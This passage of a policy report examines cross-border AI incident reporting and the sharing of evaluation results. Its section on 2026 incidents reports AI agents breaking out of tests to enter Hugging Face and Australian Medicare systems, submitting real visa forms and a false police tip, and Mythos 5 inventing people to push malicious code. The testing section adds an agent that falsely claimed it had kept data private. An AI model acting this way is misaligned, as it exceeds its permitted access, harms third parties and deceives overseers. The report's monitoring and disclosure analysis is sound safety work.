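The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider and the authorities about serious incidents. A hospital running an open model could at least report which file it downloaded, and a fingerprint calculated from that file would identify the exact version. If the vendor had retrained the model first, the fingerprint would be different, so the report would also have to name the original model.

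### The case for keeping duties narrow

If developers had to report every near miss, they could spend a lot of time on reports that nobody reads. The federal guidance advises companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a month in testing, and one in a thousand nearly crosses a boundary. That developer would have to file 1,000 reports a month. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more selective aim of getting actionable information to the right people in time.

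Germany's jump in non-serious drug reports partly supports this worry. But regulators coped with the extra reports by using software to rank them, and AI agencies could do the same. They could also require full reports only for severe events and accept monthly counts of minor ones. Separating the two would require an agreed severity scale, which the federal guidance leaves for future work.

Legal exposure is a stronger objection because it affects what companies write. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which records what failed and when engineers knew, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access. A criminal case over an agent's break-in might therefore be difficult, but companies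 could still face regulatory fines and private lawsuits.

A common remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that a company will not face certain penalties over what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one for developers, and GovAI wants governments to pilot the idea. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. A month earlier, the task force had threatened companies that failed to report with unspecified consequences. Injured people could still sue even if agencies limited their own enforcement.

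A national safe harbour also protects developers only in the country that grants it. If the US government promised a developer leniency and then forwarded its report to the EU, the EU could use the report as evidence for a fine. Developers would then put less in their reports, so the US government would lose information too. Any agreement to exchange full reports would probably have to bar the receiving country from using them to punish developers, though its regulators could still open an investigation based on evidence they had gathered themselves.

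### Could two countries add their reports together?

Suppose three things happen in a year. The hospital's assistant makes its tenfold dosing error. An agent in a test submits incomplete forms to a real government website and does no harm. An attacker tricks a company's agent into deleting valuable files by hiding instructions in a web page. The definitions would probably classify them as follows.

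| Event | OECD | US federal guidance | EU "serious incident" | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing error, four days' illness | Incident | Not a control incident | Only if the harm to health is serious | No |
| Harmless forms sent to a real website | At most a hazard | Control incident | No | No |
| Attacker tricks agent into deleting files | Incident | Not a control incident | Only if the damage is serious | No, unless catastrophic |

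A country would count two incidents under the OECD's definition and one under the federal definition, with no event in both totals. The federal guidance excludes the deleted files because it treats an attacker's hidden commands as instructions, so the agent did not act uninstructed. Each definition suits its purpose. The OECD is interested in harm, and the American agencies want to know when operators lose control of their agents. An office that added the two totals would get three, but that number would be meaningless because the totals count different things.

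Two countries using the OECD's form could still classify the dosing error differently. One might call the AI a "direct cause", because it wrote the wrong number. Another might choose "human error", because the vendor had not set the assistant up for decimal commas, or "overreliance", because a doctor signed the letter without checking it. People can select several of these, which reflects the facts but makes the counts harder to compare. The form's categories are also too broad to identify a dosing error. The closest match would be physical harm from a system that generates content, which could equally describe harm from a dangerous recipe.

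Identifying the model is even harder because the OECD's field for the system's name and version is optional free text. For the same product, one hospital might enter the assistant's brand name, another "version 4.1" and a third the developer's name, and software could not reliably match these entries. An AI equivalent of WHODrug, the dictionary of medicines, would require developers to give each version a permanent identifier and vendors to disclose which version their product used on a given day.

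For now, two countries could reasonably compare broad groups of incidents, such as deaths linked to self-driving cars, after checking that they used the same definition. They could not run the three-country calculation for version 4.1, because it needs both a failure code and a reliable model name. Adding those would not require new cryptography or an export of patient data. To start, the common form would only need to require the model version from professional submitters and add a date, a country, a shared case number and a more detailed list of failures.

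## What the incidents of 2026 show about cross-border learning

News of the main AI incidents of 2026 spread through blog posts, press statements and emails rather than a common reporting form. Enough is now public about four of them to trace who knew what, and when. In all four, AI agents built on models from the American developers OpenAI or Anthropic went beyond what their operators intended during training or testing.

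| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the operator told those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own systems | By 21 July | 16 July |
| Entry into Australia's Medicare statistics service | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Visa forms on a US government site | May and August | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 9 October |
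| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | 25–28 July | The testers, 28 July | Before 4 August | 4 August |

### Two halves of one break-in

Hugging Face, a company with offices in New York and Paris, hosts models and datasets for AI developers. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had contained the attack and gone to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally with some safeguards turned off, and they had left the test environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face's servers.

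OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026), but could not tell from them who had set the agents their task. OpenAI knew the task and had noticed unusual activity in its own network. It realised that its test was connected to the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The companies could probably have matched their evidence by sharing only a range of dates and a list of stolen credentials. Both are sensitive, but more for security reasons than for privacy ones.

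The agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI notified the EU and contacted service owners directly, but it did not name the services or their countries in its statement. It also told the maker of a software package about a flaw the agents had exploited. If the maker fixes the flaw, customers in any country can protect themselves by installing the fix, without reading an incident report.

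An earlier warning came in the first days of July, when the agents broke into one of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem by 6 July and resumed training, but two days later the agents were coordinating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A rule requiring reports of near misses might have alerted other developers to one of them. But OpenAI had the full logs and still misjudged the danger, so a foreign regulator with a one-page summary would probably not have done better.

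### Eighty-three days to reach an Australian inbox

In June OpenAI asked an internal research agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to look into medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Documents later tabled in parliament put it at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

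Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

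Data-export law is unlikely to have caused these delays. The email described a computer system and contained no patient data, and the last nine days of delay occurred within a single government. An agreed list of contacts in each country would have required almost no resources and might have saved a week.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was also more informative than the public debate that followed. In it, OpenAI told the agency that the model had created a small test file on an internal server and read it back. Albanese also said that the model had written files to the server, but on 24 September, two weeks after the email, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. A health ministry in another country that followed only the news would have thought the point was in dispute.

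That ministry would have wanted to know that an agent doing ordinary research may go past the public pages of a statistics site, and roughly when this one did, so that it could check its own records for June. To search them well, it would also have needed a technical description of the agent's requests, which Services Australia could safely share only after repairing the flaw. It would not have needed any information about Australian patients. OpenAI and the Australian government both say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

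### Visa forms and a false tip

An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The case is a useful comparison for cross-border incidents because the developer and the affected website were both American. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The first application therefore went undetected by Anthropic for about four months, even though no national border separated the company from the affected website.

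Anthropic published a report the next day confirming the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but Curi and colleagues write that it gave no details about the other government agencies involved. The numbers above came from a State Department official. A consular service in another country would have had to follow the American press to learn that a visa system was among the affected sites.

The lesson for that consular service is that when a practice form fails to load, a model may find the real one and submit it. Before the model sent the false police tip, Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Any laboratory that relies on a list of prohibited actions could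 check its list for the same gap. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### The UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its incident much faster. In July it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

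In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI told GitHub, the American platform that hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. The institute published its account a week after discovering the problem.

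The evidence was again in several places. The institute had the records of the runs, GitHub had the accounts, Anthropic knew how it had trained the model, and the people the agent contacted could have been anywhere. This time, though, the testers made the incident repeatable for others. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

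No one needs a real volunteer's name to use these findings. A tester in another country could write a simulation with a fictional volunteer and run it on whatever models were available. Running it on Mythos 5 under the original conditions would be harder, since the institute was able to turn off the misuse filters only because it was a trusted partner of the developers. For most governments, access to the model would be a bigger obstacle than access to the British records.

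### Was the useful part personal data?

The table sorts what investigators learned, or might have needed, into three kinds of fact.

| Incident | About the model's behaviour | About the victim | About people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents facing a hard test looked for the answers on real servers | Systems reached, credentials stolen, flaws to repair | Anyone described in the five customer datasets reached |
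| Medicare statistics | An agent asked to do research went past the public pages | Files read and created, the server's flaw | None found |
| Visa forms | A model whose practice form failed used the real one | Dates and number of false applications | Any applicant details on the forms |
| UK test | An agent invented people to get harmful code accepted | The software project and the accounts involved | The volunteer and others whom the agent contacted |

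OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026). By 30 July, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic started the search because it had learned that an agent in a supposedly closed test had reached a real company. It did not need Hugging Face's logs or anyone's personal data to do so.

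However, the search missed a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. If Anthropic had noticed the fourth case in January and published it, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own tests six months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The information that might have helped most went unshared because nobody had read the log it was in, not because a border blocked it.

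All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by the same outside company, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. On 29 July the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a similar mistake in tests of OpenAI's models. In one of those tests, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Testing companies may work for developers in several countries, so a warning about a faulty test could be as useful abroad as a warning about a model. Such a warning might embarrass the testing company or reveal how its tests work, but it would not identify a patient or a user.

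For the organisations that the agents attacked, facts about their own systems mattered more. Services Australia could not repair its server using only a general description of how research agents behave. But only the victim and the maker of any faulty software needed these facts. Sending them to thirty governments before a repair was ready would have added risk and taught most of those governments very little.

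Personal details were needed mainly to contact people who might have been harmed. In the UK case, GitHub already knew which accounts the agent had approached, so UK AISI could work through GitHub without giving a third country a list of names. Full transcripts matter more when investigators disagree about why a model acted as it did. UK AISI was initially unsure when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real, and both the institute and Anthropic published analyses on 23 October. A country without the transcripts would have to trust those analyses or run its own simulation.

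Personal data does not appear to have been the most useful thing to send abroad in any of the four incidents. Information about the agents' behaviour and the conditions that produced it was more useful to other developers and testers, and security details were more useful to the victims. This fits the earlier conclusion that secrecy will limit early exchanges more than privacy law will. The same may not be true of other kinds of harm, because all four incidents involved agents acting on computer systems. In the invented hospital case, for example, the evidence of the dropped decimal comma was in a patient's notes, which are personal data.

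### Why four cases give no rate

Most of these incidents are public because OpenAI, Anthropic or UK AISI searched for them and chose to disclose what they found. A developer that never searched its logs would have nothing to disclose and would look safer than OpenAI or Anthropic. So the absence of Google, Meta and the Chinese developers from these four cases is no evidence that their agents behave better.

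Incident counts are hard to use even when the number of runs is known. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the UK test, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search found three serious cases in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. The first rate is almost 10,000 times the second, but the models, tasks and definitions of an incident all differed, and many of Anthropic's runs may never have had internet access. The nine UK runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

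Disclosure dates are also a poor measure of whether such incidents became more common during 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, developers searched months of old logs, and by October they had reported events from January, May and June. That search would probably have produced a burst of reports in the autumn even if the number of incidents had not changed.

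## What joint testing shows about sharing evaluation results

The agent incidents of 2026 were hard to compare because the models, tasks and definitions all differed. Testers can standardize all three in advance. They can also use fictional people in their tests, so privacy law rarely stops them from sending the results abroad.

There are other obstacles to sharing tests and their results. Once test questions become public, a developer can train a model on them, which raises its score without improving the model. The strongest models run on their developers' computers, and a foreign tester may have no more access than an ordinary customer. Dangerous findings need the same secrecy as security incidents. Some of the best test material, such as hospital scans, falls under the same privacy laws as patients' notes.

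### What the safety institutes tested

Government institutes have practised testing AI together since November 2024. Their network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

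| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards, in ten languages |
| Published July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Four unnamed models, two in each part | Agent tasks, in nine languages for fraud and leaks |
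| 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 routine office, customer-service and personal tasks |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths test. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the teams shared code and transcripts to find out why the scores differed. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they aligned these choices, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

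On the reading test, scores ranged from 73.3% in the UK to 82.7% in the US. This time the gap came from the teams' methods rather than a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason and spent longer refining detailed instructions, whereas the British and Singaporean teams used basic ones. A regulator worried about what a skilled user could get out of a model would want the American approach, though the British one may be closer to what a casual user would see.

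The second exercise relied on knowledge that a single institute would struggle to find in its own country. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members translated more than 6,000 prompts and that speakers of each language marked the answers. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions. A tester who could read only the opening warning might have marked such an answer as safe.

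Agents were harder to mark. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the third exercise, two AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of the fraud and data-leak tasks, depending on the judge and language. When agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed them for starting, while some AI judges passed them for not finishing. Each language had only 156 tasks per model, so a two-point difference between countries would be about three tasks, far fewer than the judges got wrong.

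The hacking part of that exercise varied one setting at a time. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, but doubling the limit hardly helped. Testers can't easily know in advance which settings will matter for a new model, so they need to report all of them.

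The institutes mostly used open models or ones available through ordinary programming interfaces, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether governments would share secret test questions or their privileged access to an unreleased model. The participant lists for the second and third exercises also omit the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

### Two teams, the same 12 tasks

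For the latest exercise, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring but built their test software separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes tests in which agents did ordinary jobs such as handling a refund or booking a flight. The risk was that an agent would pass information to the wrong person while trying to be helpful, without anyone attacking it. In one task, the agent had to send another company a summary of a meeting whose notes mentioned a possible lawsuit against that company.

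Each institute wrote six tasks and ran all 12 tasks ten times with each agent, for a combined total of 720 runs. The same AI judge marked every run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safe handling of data.

| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
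|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the paired scores are close. The exception is agent B on Singapore's tasks, where chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred comparisons, although one such gap is a little less surprising among six comparisons. The whole gap came from correctness. Agent B handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60, so the two teams would have agreed about its data safety but disagreed about how often it completed the tasks correctly.

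The two teams would also have disagreed about which agent was most competent at Korea's tasks. Agent B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, and agent A met the most in Korea's. Any of several differences in setup could have contributed. In Singapore's software, the agent and a simulated user took turns to speak, whereas in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The teams also set different limits on the length of a run and connected the agents to different versions of some services.

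The small gap for agent A on Korea's tasks arose because Singapore excluded four runs that had reached its step limit. Singapore therefore reported 12 successes in 56 runs (21.4%), while Korea reported 12 in 60 (20.0%). If Singapore had counted the unfinished runs as failures, both institutes would have reported 20.0%.

A high safety score can also be misleading when an agent fails early. If an agent never sent an email, it couldn't put a password in one, so the judge marked that criterion as not applicable and left it out of the score. On Korea's tasks, the judge excluded 2.5% of agent C's safety criteria in Singapore and 19.1% in Korea. Baek and colleagues therefore report the excluded share alongside the safety score.

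### One model, four scores

Suppose a laboratory tests version 4.1, the model behind the hospital's assistant, on 100 fictional prescriptions and runs each one ten times. The model always copies 70 of the doses correctly. Another 20 contain decimal commas, and it gets each of those right half the time. The remaining ten use unusual units, and it always gets them wrong.

| How the laboratory scores the test | Score |
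|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 80% |
| Correct in at least one of ten attempts | 90% |
| Correct in all ten attempts | 70% |
| Average, with a length limit that cuts off five of the 70 reliable answers | 75% |

A laboratory looking for dangerous abilities might prefer the second rule, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a hospital should prefer the third. The choice can matter just as much with real tests. On the easier set of 79 hacking tasks in the third exercise, one model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not others.

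### What a shared result must contain

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first agreed guidance, advises testers to record the model version, the company serving the model, the code and all relevant settings. Results may differ between companies serving the same model because they can set different limits or compress the weights. The guidance does not cover agents, which the network plans to work on next. A minimum record for the dosing test might look like this.

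| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1, the company serving it and the test date |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning effort, vendor's instructions (or a fingerprint of them, if secret) |
| Tools and safeguards | Can search a list of medicines; no internet; normal safeguards on |
| Test | Dosing test 1.0: 100 fictional prescriptions in English, 20 with decimal commas |
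| Scoring rule | Correct only if all ten attempts are correct; unfinished runs count as wrong |
| Checks | Software compared the doses; a pharmacist checked a sample |
| Result | 70 out of 100; 95% interval from 60% to 78% |
| Interests | Who paid, and any ties to the vendor |

Only the vendor's instructions are likely to be hard to share. A second laboratory could use a fingerprint of the instructions to confirm that it had the same ones, but it would still need the vendor's permission to obtain them.

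The interval shows how much the score might change with another 100 prescriptions of the same kind. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. But an interval can't correct for an unrepresentative test. In a country that writes every dose with a decimal comma, version 4.1 would almost never get a prescription right ten times in a row. The description of the test could therefore matter more to a foreign hospital than the interval.

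By this standard, the institutes' own published results are incomplete. The institutes named the two models in the second exercise but did not disclose which one earned which score, and they identified the agents in the latest exercise only as A, B and C. Leaving out these details is reasonable in studies of testing methods, especially with so few tasks, but a hospital could not use the findings to choose between products.

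### Sending the model to the data

Realistic brain scans are much harder to invent than fictional prescriptions. Federated evaluation avoids the need to invent them by sending the model to the hospitals that hold real scans, much as the health networks send a query to their partners' records. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes MedPerf, an open platform for this kind of testing from the industry consortium MLCommons.

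1. A committee defines the medical task and supplies one program that prepares the data and another that calculates the score.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation program on its own scans and registers the dataset with a central server. The scans stay in the hospital.
3. A developer packages its model so that it will run on the hospitals' computers, and registers it too.
4. The committee and the hospital approve the pairing of model and dataset.
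5. The hospital downloads the model, runs it and compares its output with the answers its own experts have marked.
6. The hospital reviews the scores and sends them to the server.

The largest demonstration was a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, in which MedPerf helped to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues found that the models performed well on average but failed on particular kinds of data (*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms with the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge*, 2025). A test set from one or two hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

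Scores alone don't explain a failure, though. If a model does badly in one hospital, the cause could be an unusual scanner, an unusual group of patients or an error in the experts' markings, and somebody at that hospital has to find out which. The hospitals must also agree on what a correct outline is, or their scores won't be comparable.

MedPerf protects the hospital's data better than it protects the developer's model, because the hospital receives a copy of the model. Developers of small medical models may accept that under a contract, but the developer of a leading language model almost certainly would not, and few hospitals have computers that could run such a model. Sending discharge letters to the developer's servers instead would export the patient data.

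### Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried two ways around this problem. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes both. One was a remote audit of recommendation algorithms for the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque attacks. In a remote audit, the company keeps its real data on its own server and gives the researcher invented data in the same format. The researcher writes analysis code and tests it on the invented data. The company then reads the code, runs it on the real data and releases the result.

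The audits showed that outsiders could study a company's systems without copying its data. But the company sees the researcher's code and can refuse to run it, so this method protects the company's secrets better than the researcher's. It would suit counting dosing errors in a vendor's logs, but not running secret test questions about biological weapons, because the developer could read them.

The other pilot, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The two sides first agree on a test program. The hardware then produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded. After checking the statement, the developer sends its encrypted model and the institute sends its encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result. The pilot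 used a small public model and harmless questions as stand-ins, so it demonstrated the procedure without risking real secrets.

Testing a leading model would require many processors working together, and testing an agent might also require tools and a simulated network inside the protected area. The signed statement identifies the program, but it does not show that the model the developer supplied is the one its customers use. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the released model for comparison, but customers would still have to trust that the developer was running that version.

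The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from several widely used kinds of enclave with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it hosts the enclave in its own data centre. A third party trusted by both sides would be a better host, although two rival governments might struggle to agree on one.

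### What to publish and what to hold back

ISED recommends openness by default, with more detail for trusted governments and testing institutes than for the public. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

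When testers withhold their questions, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the expected answers are right. The maths scores in the first exercise became consistent only because three governments showed one another their code and transcripts. Singapore and Korea also needed the full records to catch an agent that disclosed a customer's internal risk flags and then reported that it had kept them private. With only a score from a secret test, such problems would have stayed hidden.

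Publishing every question can also make a test less reliable. ISED warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar training material, so withholding only a few gives little protection. For the dosing test, a laboratory might publish 20 of the 100 prescriptions and let institutes in two or three other countries inspect the remaining 80. If a later version did much better on the published 20 than on comparable secret ones, its developer had probably trained it on the test without fixing the underlying error.

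Dangerous findings need different rules about who sees what. If a tester discovers a phrase that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer needs the exact wording. Another country's institute may also need it to check whether models made in its own country have the same weakness. The public can learn the model version, the general type of danger and whether the developer has fixed the problem.

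## What governments have proposed, and how a system could work

Singapore and South Korea could compare their test results because they had agreed on the tasks and scoring beforehand. Governments have no such agreement for AI incidents. Between September and November 2026 they made several proposals, which differ in what information countries would share with one another and why.

### Singapore's pilot

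Lawrence Wong proposed his pilot on 28 October at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway and attended by 22 countries and the European Commission. According to AsiaOne, he argued that most knowledge about the safety of the strongest models comes from the companies that build them. But governments and businesses also use these models and run into failures that the developers may never see. Many of those failures don't legally have to be reported, especially when nobody is hurt, but Wong wants countries to collect reports of them anyway.

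Participants would test the shared categories and the secure exchange before deciding whether a wider arrangement could work. Wong also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the practical work. The hypothetical hospital's dosing error would suit this pilot because it is a user's report of a failure too small to fall under the American state laws.

The pilot is still an idea. According to EconoTimes, Finland and Norway promised expert-level talks among interested countries, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted Wong's plan. The meeting followed a September declaration, which Singapore also signed, that asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and asked UN members to consider an international institution.

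Another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, argued the same month that countries could cooperate without regulating AI in the same way. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that Tan wanted enough agreement on a few practical matters, including incident reports, that "competition does not become recklessness". This is a sensible aim, but the agreement would have to be quite detailed, because two governments can both favour incident reporting and still define incidents so differently that no event meets both definitions.

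### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the text does not define an incident.

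The first session of the dialogue had already taken place that month, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using an existing forum let the governments start quickly, but it could expose the dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, though Trump and Xi agreed in November to maintain it.

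The next session was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It is unclear whether it took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the November session.

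However, the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a dialogue session nor the channel. On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026) still described the next session as set for that month. There appears to be no public report of a separate session, though officials could have held one quietly. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

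The channel also lacks public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, which had spoken to people close to the negotiations, gave a fuller list of issues to settle in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). It wanted the two sides to define what counts as a major risk, agree on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and set consequences for a side that failed to report. Bessent's public agenda only partly overlapped with this list. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

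Even with clear rules, the channel would serve a different purpose from Singapore's pilot. It would mainly stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, so it would not handle incidents such as a hospital's dosing error. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, compares it to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War and warns that without shared criteria, a technical event could still look hostile.

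### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call's main advantage over the other proposals is that developers signed it too, because a developer may hold the only logs of an incident and a system that includes only governments could miss a lot.

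Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His timetable looks optimistic, given that the EMA took until 2025 to settle which fields to withhold from drug reports sent abroad, even though the national authorities it worked with already shared a database and a privacy law.

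### Seven choices, two very different systems

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices. The two most specific proposals leave much of that design undecided.

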